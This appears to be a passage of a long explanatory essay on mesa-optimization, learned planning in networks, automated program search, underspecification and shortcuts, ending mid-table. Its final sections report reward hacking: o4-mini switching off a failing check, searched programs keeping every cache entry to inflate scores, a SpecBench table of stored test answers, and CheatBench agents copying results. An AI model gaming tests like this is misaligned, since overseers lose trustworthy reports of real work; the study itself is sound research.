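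### Mesa-optimization

An inner learner raises the question of what objective it pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. *Mesa-optimization* occurs when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. The model's objective is called the *mesa-objective*, and the training objective is called the *base objective*.

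Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a good design.

The argument that the two objectives may differ goes roughly like this:

1. **Training can produce a system that searches.** This has some support from the planning experiments described below, though they found only parts of what the definition requires.
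2. **Training selects systems by their outputs.** This is true of standard methods almost by definition. Some also penalise large weights, but that does little to control what a system is searching for.
3. **Different objectives can produce the same outputs in training.** Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward. The lender's scanned forms showed a network picking up a similar coincidence, although it affected a feature and not an objective.
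4. **Training may favour the wrong objective.** A rough substitute can be simpler to represent or cheaper to use. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. It is easier just to dislike pain. Hubinger and colleagues support this step with theory and an analogy to evolution, not with experiments.
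5. **The system can remain competent when conditions change.** If the doors are now blue and other objects are red, the agent may skilfully navigate to the wrong thing. An agent whose skills also failed would just get lost. The maze is a thought experiment, so it shows what could happen but not how often it would.

The second and third steps are enough to show that a system's objective could differ from the one used in training, but not that it usually will. Whether it usually does depends on which of the matching objectives training tends to produce.

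Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of why varied tasks might encourage search. Training has a fixed amount of effort to spend, either on ready-made responses or on building a system that can search. Suppose the budget is 10,000 units, and the ability to do x units of search on any task costs x² to build. The rest goes into ready-made responses, shared among N kinds of task. Each kind gets

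(10,000 − x²)/N + x

With 10 kinds of task, the best x is 5, and ready-made responses provide nearly all of the total of about 1,000. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50, which is 40% of the total of 125. I chose x² for illustration, and the researchers warn that the model relies on many questionable assumptions.

### Finding plans inside networks

Wang and colleagues found an early hint of planning in one of their tasks. The agent's first choice usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one place paid out much more often. When a choice leads to the less likely place and the agent is rewarded there, an agent that simply repeats rewarded choices will make the same choice again, while one that plans will switch to the choice that usually leads there. The trained agent switched, although its training algorithm involved no planning. The researchers noted that the behaviour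 could have other explanations, so stronger evidence has to come from inside the network.

Sokoban is a good game in which to look for planning, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, which has no built-in planning procedure. They looked for concepts that a plan would require by using probes, which are simple models trained to read a particular concept from a network's internal signals. They then followed how plans formed in those signals.

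A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the plans they had found and confirmed that this affected what the agent did. The way the plans formed strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computation, as one would expect if the agent was using that computation to plan.

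Like most chess programs, Leela Chess Zero looks ahead with a hand-written search procedure, but it also has a network that suggests moves. The version of the network described in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) has about 109 million weights. It takes a single board position and gives a probability for each legal move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) uses puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves to test whether this network looks ahead by itself.

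*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the network's internal signals with signals from an altered board, then measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. Replacing the signals at squares where pieces would land later in the best line had unusually large effects. Some attention heads, which are separate units within an attention layer, carried information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the current one.

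The experiment followed only one line of play, so it didn't show whether the network compares several lines and picks the best. It also used unusually complex positions, and simple rules of thumb may be enough in most others. Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles in which the network loses track of the right answer, and concludes that learned preferences override look-ahead.

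### Learners, planners and objectives

Evidence for one kind of inner process is easy to mistake for evidence of another, but each needs its own test.

| Inner process | What it does | A direct test | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Improves at a new task while its weights stay fixed | Freeze the weights and measure improvement | Bandit agents, transformers trained on regression |
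| Planner | Uses possible later steps to choose the current one | Alter the later steps inside the network and see whether the choice changes | The Sokoban agent, and Leela in complex positions |
| Objective | Ranks possible outcomes or plans | Alter the ranking inside the network and see whether it pursues something else | Only in a narrow sense, in transformers trained on regression |

The bandit agent learns, but it doesn't need to plan because pulling a lever doesn't lead to a new position. Leela's network looks ahead, but the version in these experiments receives one board at a time and doesn't learn from the previous one. Von Oswald and colleagues call their regression transformers mesa-optimizers because they reduce the error on the examples in the prompt. Even if reducing that error counts as an inner objective, it closely matches the training objective, so it isn't the mismatch that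 worried Hubinger and colleagues.

Watching what a system does is not enough to identify its objective either. If the maze agent goes to a red object instead of a blue door, it may be comparing routes by whether they end at something red, or it may simply turn towards red without searching. The two kinds of agent could behave identically in that maze, but blocking the direct path might distinguish them, since only the one that searches would be likely to find a way round.

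## Programs found by automated search

Researchers had to train probes and alter the network's internal signals to find plans inside the Sokoban agent. *Program search* automatically generates source code, tests it and selects it by its score. Programmers can understand some of the resulting programs by reading the code carefully, but others have needed the same kind of experiments as a neural network.

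### The search loop

Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, describe the loop used by FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023:

1. Start with a large number of programs, which can all be copies of one simple program.
2. Run them all, discard those whose output has the wrong form, and keep the few with the highest scores.
3. Give some of these to a language model and ask it for many new programs that resemble them.
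4. Return to step 2 with the new programs.

A person writes the scoring code, which the search can't change, and this code is the person's only firm control over what the programs do. Ellenberg and colleagues wanted programs that return two lists, but one high-scoring program returned three. The scoring code ignored the extra list, so removing it wouldn't have raised the program's score.

Since 2020, the biggest change in program search has been in how the new programs are made.

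### From random edits to language models

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google searched for learning programs by making random edits. Each program had three parts, all initially empty: one set up the learner's memory, one made predictions, and one learned from the correct answers. An edit could add or delete an instruction, change what an instruction worked on, or rewrite a whole part, using only basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. But most random edits to working code break it or achieve nothing, so this approach needs a huge number of attempts.

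In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues used random edits to search for an update rule, starting from AdamW instead of an empty program. They then removed instructions that made little difference, which left a rule called Lion:

blend = 0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient

new weight = old weight − step size × sign(blend)

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

Lion blends the current gradient with momentum, a running average of past gradients, and uses only whether the result is positive or negative. If the momentum is 0.5 and the gradient is −1, a blend of 90% momentum and 10% gradient is 0.35, so the weight falls by one step size. A blend of 0.0035 would have the same effect. Lion also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It keeps one running average per weight where Adam keeps two, so it needs less memory.

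FunSearch replaced the random edits with edits written by a language model. Because the model was trained on a lot of human code, its edits are much more likely to run, and they often reuse ideas that people have found helpful. FunSearch's best-known result was an eight-dimensional *cap set*, a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line. It had 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

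Google DeepMind followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can edit whole programs instead of a single function. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. According to Ellenberg and colleagues, mathematicians have used it in dozens of cases to match or slightly improve on the best known examples, but the improvements are usually hard to interpret.

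### Agents that run research cycles

In 2026, researchers applied the loop to whole machine-learning projects. Each program now has to prepare data, train a model and make predictions, so a single test can take hours and careless attempts can waste a lot of time.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, arrange the attempts as a tree in which each program branches off from the one it modifies. An attempt earns −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs without improving on the best program in its branch, and 2 if it does improve on it. Early in the search, the system mostly extends the branch with the highest value of

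average reward + c × √(ln(visits to the parent + 1) / visits to the branch)

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one branch has averaged 1.5 over 20 visits and its only neighbour has averaged 1.2 over two. With c = 0.5, the totals are 1.70 and 1.83, so the search picks the less-visited branch. With c = 0.2, they are 1.58 and 1.45, so it picks the branch with the higher average. MLEvolve lowers c as time runs out. When a branch stops improving, it can also show the language model the best programs from other branches. Given 12 hours per task, half the usual time, MLEvolve won medals on 65.3% of the 75 tasks in MLE-Bench, which are modelled on data-science competitions.

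*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is given notes from human research papers and has a separate step that turns the logs of each experiment into lessons for later rounds. In one project, it searched for alternatives to the attention layers in transformers that need less computation. It began with about 150 notes from 100 papers and ran for 1,773 rounds. In a second stage of testing, on larger models, 105 of its designs beat DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative. Xu and colleagues then used five of these designs to train models with about 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba2, another human design.

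The system relied heavily on what people already knew. Xu and colleagues classed only 6.6% of the 105 designs as novel, while about half came from the notes and the rest built on earlier rounds. In another project, the system redesigned a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The best new version raised the score on one mathematics test from 67.5 to 80.0. The weakest of the five reported versions matched the original algorithm or scored slightly below it on three of the five tests.

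A high score on a benchmark doesn't show that an algorithm will work on other problems. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks such as MLE-Bench generally test an algorithm on the same problem the agent developed it for. They built DiscoGen, which generates billions of different research tasks and hides the final test datasets from the agent. On a fixed selection of these tasks, agents based on three open-weight models from 2025 produced working code in 52% to 66% of attempts. When they had to design every replaceable part of the algorithm at once, the success rate fell to between 18% and 41%. None of the agents outscored the standard human-designed code overall, and some of their programs worked only on data of the same shape as the examples the agents had seen. The strongest models are now much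 better, so these results probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Two bin-packing programs

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called BestFit puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The FunSearch team published programs that used fewer bins than BestFit on two kinds of randomly generated items, and reported that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by examining what the programs did and why it worked.

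One program, c12, packs items of 20 to 100 units into bins that hold 150. It scores each bin by how much space would remain after adding the item, then picks the bin with the highest score.

| Space that would remain | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available and would have at least 50 units left, which scores 0.99. The program therefore never picks a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left, so its fine distinctions among those bins have no effect. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the code are useless.

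Suppose an item of 50 units arrives when one bin has 65 units free and another has 90. BestFit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 units that can never be filled because no item is smaller than 20. c12 puts it in the other bin, leaving 40 units, where a later item may fit. c12 leaves a permanent gap only if it is 7 units or less.

This explains most of why c12 uses about 2% fewer bins than BestFit. It also suggests that c12 should do worse with few items, since leaving bins open only helps if enough items arrive later to fill them. When Herrmann and Pallez varied the number of items, BestFit did better on average with fewer than 90. A person can therefore use the explanation to predict how c12 will do in new conditions, which makes c12 legible as well as readable.

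The other program, c14, was designed for bins of 100 units and items that are mostly of medium size, with few small ones. It is only a few lines long. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it first calculates

(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

The program then makes this number negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. If it stopped there, it would be fairly easy to follow, because it would use a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, and otherwise nearly always start a new bin. But the last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

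The following calculation shows how this affects a 50-unit item. Both cases use the same bins, but in a different order.

| Order of the bins | Scores before the last line | Scores after the last line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 free, 80 free, empty | −33.5, −10.6, −4.1 | −33.5, 22.9, 6.5 | The bin with 80 free |
| 80 free, 60 free, empty | −10.6, −33.5, −4.1 | −10.6, −22.9, 29.4 | The empty bin |

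Whether the program opens a new bin here depends on the order of the bins, even though that order doesn't affect how well the item fits. A reader can do every step of this calculation and still not know why it should save bins over thousands of items.

Herrmann and Pallez stopped trying to interpret the code at this line and ran experiments instead. They gave c14 a long series of items and compared each placement with that of WorstFit, which puts an item in the emptiest bin already in use. When both put an item in a bin that already held something, it was usually the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not, mostly when WorstFit's placement would have left less than about 20 units of space. They concluded that, roughly, c14 puts an item in a bin that the item would fill exactly if there is one, otherwise in the emptiest bin already in use if that would leave more than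 about 20 units, and otherwise in a new bin.

Having the source code was little help in explaining c14's behaviour. The number 20 doesn't appear in the code. Herrmann and Pallez say that they would have needed the same experiments for a complete black box, and that several experiments they tried didn't help. Even their final description differs noticeably from what c14 does.

### A simpler rule

Once they had seen that both programs avoid medium-sized gaps, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

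1. If the item would leave a gap of no more than a in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin that would have at least b units left, using a standard rule to choose among them.
3. If there is no such bin, start a new one.

They tried many values of a and b for each kind of item.

| Items | a | b | Improvement on FunSearch's program | Improvement on BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
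| 20 to 100 units, all sizes equally likely | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Mostly medium-sized | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The two-number rule's lead over c14 is tiny, and some of it may come from picking the best values after many trials. But the rule is much easier to explain and adapt. It also did well on other distributions once retuned, whereas FunSearch's programs did not carry over to them. Tuning took a few minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch can need millions of language-model queries. The new rule still does badly when there are few items, for the same reason as c12.

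The comparison isn't entirely fair to FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez accept that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. But they found no earlier work on these versions of the problem, so FunSearch had beaten a general-purpose rule, not the best efforts of specialists. The case shows that people can extract and improve the main idea of a good program found by search, but for c14 most of that work came after reading the code.

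### A program that worked before anyone knew why

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a happier case. The mathematician Williamson worked with Ellenberg and others on a question about orderings. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program that performed well, but they did not know why.

Two orderings of n things are neighbours if a single swap turns one into the other. Some sets of 2^d orderings form a *hypercube*, in which each ordering corresponds to one setting of d independent switches, and flipping any one switch makes one swap. The mathematicians wanted to know how large d can be for a given n.

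Four things are enough to show how such a set works. Take the numbers 0 to 3, call 0 and 1 small and 2 and 3 large, and require each half of the list to contain one small number and one large number. That leaves four choices:

- whether the small number comes first or second in the first half
- whether it comes first or second in the second half
- which small number is in the first half
- which large number is in the first half

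One swap reverses any of these four choices without affecting the others, so they give 2^4 = 16 of the 24 possible orderings.

Ellenberg and colleagues searched for hypercubes indirectly, by having the programs maximise a related quantity that is quick to compute and, in the cases that mattered, equals the number of switches. They began with FunSearch, which developed a program for n = 11 that scored 17 at that size but only 13 at n = 13. A new run starting from this program raised the score at n = 13 to 21 with a single change, replacing n/3 with n/4 in one place. Each fraction rounds down to 3 at the size where it worked, and when the mathematicians tried different values by hand, they found that using 3 at every size was best. Their edited program scored 2n − 5 at every size, which was no better than they could already do themselves.

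The mathematicians then used AlphaEvolve. They scored each program by its average result over every n from 10 to 50, and asked in the prompt for a general construction instead of a search. AlphaEvolve tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs in one night, which cost about $70 at public prices. The table compares the pattern in its best program with the mathematicians' own construction.

| n | Mathematicians' construction (2n − 4) | AlphaEvolve's pattern |
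|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 64 | 124 | 192 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The program was long, and most of it was irrelevant. One optimisation routine seems almost never to have run, and another part searched through many constructions but always chose the same one. Within a few days, the mathematicians worked out that when n is a power of two, the rest of the program writes each position in binary and reverses the digits to get the number that goes there. With n = 8, for example, and counting from 0, position 3 is 011, which becomes 110, so position 3 holds 6. The full ordering is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This ordering is one corner of the hypercube, and the same list backwards is the opposite corner.

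They then proved that these two orderings are the ends of a hypercube whenever the number of items is a power of two. The hypercube contains the orderings that spread the numbers evenly at every scale, as the four-number example does with halves. For n = 2^m numbers, it has m × 2^(m−1) switches. There are too few orderings to fill a hypercube with twice as many. Eight numbers have 40,320 orderings, enough for at most 15 switches, and the construction has 12.

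People came to understand the program, or at least the part that mattered. Before the search, they had even found the same two orderings of eight things, without noticing the binary pattern. Earlier programs in the logs had also used digit reversal for powers of two. The search dropped them because they did badly at other sizes, which counted towards the average, but a different scoring rule would have kept them.

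This program was easier to explain than c14 because its working part was a single exact pattern, which the mathematicians could check at many sizes and then try to prove. The benefits of c14 appear only as an average over random items. FunSearch's cap set, also from mathematics, has been harder to explain. Ellenberg and colleagues say that nobody has found a satisfying reason why it is so large, and that there may not be one.

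### Choosing the simplest program that fits

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, rewarded simplicity as well as performance, unlike the bin-packing search, which rewarded only performance. They used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The players were 411 people and four language models, playing against bots that followed patterns of varying difficulty.

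The search scored each program on how well it predicted and on its *Halstead effort*, which estimates how hard code is to understand from the number of operators and operands in it. Many programs predicted almost equally well, so for each kind of player the researchers chose the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best.

All the chosen programs learn which moves work well and record the opponent's habits. They differ mainly in what they record. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash count how often each move follows each other move, and the one for OpenAI's GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table.

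A rock, paper, scissors bot might play each move a third of the time but always play paper after rock. Counting its moves wouldn't help predict the next one, but tracking which move follows which would soon reveal the pattern. Such tracking would explain why these three models won more often than people did, particularly against two of the harder bots, which people beat only about as often as they would have by chance.

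These programs provide a much clearer explanation than c14, with almost no loss of accuracy. The best-fitting AlphaEvolve programs also predicted moves at least about as well as a neural network. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses because a player could produce the same moves by some other process. The program for people also describes an average, which may not match any one person.

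Rewarding simplicity may not always be enough to make a program understandable. Halstead effort measures the code, and c14's code is already very short. The program is hard to understand because of how one line behaves over thousands of items.

### Proofs and explanations

A proof that a program is correct doesn't always explain why it works. Williamson gives the example of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ). Its proof relies on a computer check of thousands of cases, and many mathematicians still wanted to understand why the theorem is true. By contrast, the explanation of c12 in terms of unusable gaps is fairly convincing, but Herrmann and Pallez support it with experiments rather than a theorem.

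*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large language model by having a small one draft several words, which the large one then checks all at once. The difficulty is doing this without changing how often each word appears. For example, if the large model would choose "cat" as the next word 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, while the small model would choose each half the time, the two together must still produce "cat" 70% of the time.

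1. If the small model drafts "cat", the system always accepts it, because the large model likes "cat" more than the small one does. This produces "cat" 50% of the time.
2. If it drafts "dog", the system accepts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This produces "dog" 30% of the time.
3. In the remaining 20% of cases, the system rejects "dog" and writes "cat" instead, because "cat" is the only word that is still short of its proper share.

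"Cat" therefore appears 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, matching the large model's probabilities. In general, if the large model gives a word probability p and the small one gives it q, the system drafts and accepts the word with probability min(p, q). Replacements supply the missing p − min(p, q). Anyone who follows the proof knows why the method works. It works however poor the small model is, although a poor one saves less time.

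In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a search around proofs like this one. They had language models write 89 published algorithms as proofs with explicit assumptions, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. To invent a new algorithm, their system changes one assumption, redoes the parts of the proof that depend on it, and only then writes and tests the code. The table shows its three main discoveries. The first concerns the *KV cache*, the information about earlier text that a language model stores and reuses.

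| Task | Assumption that changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting entries from the KV cache to save memory | Keep an entry if the attention heads that share it use it on average, not if any single head does | Score of 75.7, compared with 74.1 for the best published method tested |
| Removing weights from a trained model | Compare weights across a whole matrix, not within each row | Prediction measure of 6.78, compared with 6.89 (lower is better) |
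| Speculative decoding | When the small model becomes unsure, add words copied from the prompt | 1.46 times normal speed, compared with 1.37 for the method it modified |

The speed gain in the last row applies to one request at a time. With 32 simultaneous requests, the new version was 11.7% slower than the method it was based on.

Because each step changes only one assumption, people can tell which decision produced a gain. This restriction seems to have little effect on performance. With ten algorithms per run on the memory task, AutoAssumption averaged 79.3, while OpenEvolve and AIDE, which search over code in the usual way, averaged 79.7 and 78.5. AutoAssumption's results also varied less between runs, though Sadalski and colleagues say that its three runs largely repeated the same moves, which makes it look steadier than it is.

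The proofs don't explain these gains. A proof can show that a program stays within its memory limit, or that speculative decoding leaves the large model's choices unchanged, but it can't show that the model will answer questions better after one kind of deletion than another. That depends on patterns in language that nobody can yet state mathematically, and Sadalski and colleagues accept that only a benchmark can measure it. People know that averaging over the attention heads, the only assumption to change, scored better, but they still need a separate explanation of why it helps.

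Proofs can catch mistakes that benchmarks miss. Sadalski and colleagues put 14 realistic bugs, such as reversing a ranking or keeping one entry too many, into five memory-saving programs. Lean rejected all 14 altered programs and accepted five harmless edits. But in 26 of 56 benchmark tests, the faulty program scored at least as well as the original, in some cases because it used more memory than the rules allowed. A search that relied on the score alone could have kept those programs as improvements. However, Lean only checks a program against a formal statement of the task, so a person has to make sure that the statement describes the right task.

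## What a vague objective leaves the machine to decide

Even a precisely stated task can have several faults. The objective can be too loose, so that many different systems satisfy it equally well. It can be wrong because it measures a *proxy*, something that usually rises with progress toward the goal but can also rise without it. Or people may know exactly what they want but be unable to measure it. The table shows what each fault would leave a lender's training procedure to determine.

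| Fault | Example | What training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Too loose | Two features predict past defaults equally well | Which of them the lender uses |
| Wrong | The objective counts correct predictions, but the lender cares about money | What the lender gives up for a higher score |
| Right but unmeasurable | The lender wants to refuse only people who would have defaulted, but never learns what refused applicants would have done | What counts as a mistake |

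### Two features with the same score

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted, and wants to use a single feature to decide whom to refuse. One candidate is a missed payment in the year before the application. The other is a nearly empty phone battery when the borrower applies, which the lender's app can read. Each flags 80 of the people who defaulted and 90 of those who repaid. Either rule is right about 80 people who defaulted and 810 who repaid, an accuracy of 89%.

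The objective gives no reason to prefer one feature to the other. A program that replaces its current choice only when something scores higher will keep whichever it tested first. The choice still matters to applicants, because the two features can flag different people. Both flag at least 60 of the same defaulters, but the others they flag could all be different people, so the two rules could disagree about up to 220 of the 1,000 borrowers.

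Suppose a phone update changes how phones report their battery level, and the battery feature starts flagging 17% of people at random. On average it will catch 17 of the 100 defaulters and clear 747 of the 900 others, so its expected accuracy falls to 76.4%. The missed-payment feature stays at 89%. The lender might not notice for months, because it still refuses 17% of applicants and defaults take time to appear.

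A checker that tests only part of an answer creates ties on a larger scale. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out the resulting 12 digits, all of them 1s or 2s. The checker tests only the last two digits. All 1,024 possible answers that end in the right two digits earn the same reward, but only one is correct.

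### How common ties are

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on new data similar to the training data. The paper argues that this is common and that such models can behave very differently once people use them.

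D'Amour and colleagues show that ties can arise even when a model describes the world perfectly. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, but at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. When they fitted this model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which training started.

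They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more on damaged ones.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
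| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on ordinary pictures, two copies gave different labels 16% of the time on average.

The same happened with models for practical use. The performance of ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the usual test. In another experiment, 100 language models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out who a pronoun refers to, but the seed partly determined how much each model relied on stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

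Newer work suggests that larger models have less of this problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger language models trained with different seeds grew more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that the predictions of medical models with more capacity conflict less, provided the extra capacity makes the models more accurate. Neither result shows that large models' predictions will also agree under unfamiliar conditions, where D'Amour and colleagues found the widest differences.

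Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models for one dataset the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One set of such models in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) had roughly 2 million members, but a small, varied sample was enough to estimate how much the whole set disagreed. A lender could therefore check this with fairly little computation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant refused a loan may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

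When models tie, people can also choose between them without losing accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. A lender who knew this could pick the second, but could not have learned it by comparing the models' accuracy.

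### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is an easy rule that works on the training data but has no causal connection to the answer, so it can fail when conditions change. The scanned-form feature in the lender's small network was a shortcut, and the battery feature may be one. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes image classifiers that focus on hair colour instead of facial features, or on the background instead of the bird. Adding information from language during training shifted their attention to the faces and birds and improved their accuracy. Language models also use shortcuts, and *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists several, including favouring common labels and relying on the order of a prompt.

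A wrong objective can lead to a shortcut, just as a loose one can. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have been based on information that wasn't in the picture. A network that ignored them would probably have scored worse, so the objective itself favoured the shortcut. But the network would be no use for examining a lesion before a doctor had.

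One way to tell the two faults apart is to train the same system several times with different random seeds. Every copy should use the shortcut if the objective favours it, but if the objective is merely loose, some copies may use it and others may not.

This check can miss a vague objective when something else pushes every copy towards the same solution. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment where language models wrote programs from vague descriptions. For 50% to 73% of the vague tasks in one collection, all ten programs from a model behaved identically. The models often missed the intended meaning, and a user who saw ten matching programs would have had no sign that the description was vague.

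### Raising the score without doing the task

Another problem with the lender's 89% accuracy is that lending to everyone would be 90% accurate, since only 100 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. A search for the most accurate rule would therefore drop both features. Suppose the lender earns £500 when a borrower repays and loses £5,000 when one defaults. Lending to everyone then loses £50,000, while refusing the 170 people flagged by either feature makes £305,000. Accuracy was a poor proxy for profit, and more data would not change that.

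Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system raises its score without doing the intended task. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a typical case in software, where the evaluator wants an AI model to fix a bug but the grading program only checks whether the code passes certain tests. OpenAI's o4-mini dealt with one bug by switching off the check that had exposed it. CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that would not really have fixed the problem, and that none of the other models it compared did so. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

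Program search is especially prone to this, because it keeps whatever scores well. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that decide which entries a language model should delete from its KV cache. Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6 while supposedly deleting 88% of the entries, suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with nothing deleted. Both programs had actually kept every entry. A small edit had removed the part of a line that selected the highest-ranked entries, and the scoring code didn't count how many were left. After the researchers repaired the line, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the team's best rule.

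The same fault displaced a good program in a later run. After 1,073 rounds, the search had found a genuine rule that scored about 90.7, but by round 1,264 a program that kept everything had replaced it as the best. Comments in the code marked the faulty line as off limits, but the search software did not enforce the restriction or pass it on to the language model making the edits.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program like this can spread through a search's whole population. Its remedy is to have a separate AI agent read each program and exclude any that exploit the scoring.

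Other searches have found different loopholes:

- *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition only at certain points. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1, so a check at those points would suggest that it is always positive, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.
- In *Progress over Points* (2025), a system for speeding up the training of language models had to supply its own loss function, because some programs raised their scores by changing the one they were given.
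- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that reward hacking became more frequent and more subtle when language models could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 30 large programming tasks. Agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that used those features together. One task was to write a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a computer. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, and later a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests.

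| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The search chose the table because it ranked programs by the visible tests. Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but much of it may just be unfinished work that the visible tests missed.

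Agents can also look for the answer instead of working it out. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents tasks that called for honest work but left them a way to cheat. One agent, for example, had to design a protein while a colleague's finished designs were in another folder. The table shows, for some of the agents, the percentage of cases in which they tried to cheat.

| Agent | Fixing software | Designing a protein | Proving a conjecture | Average over all ten categories |
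|---|---|---|---|---|
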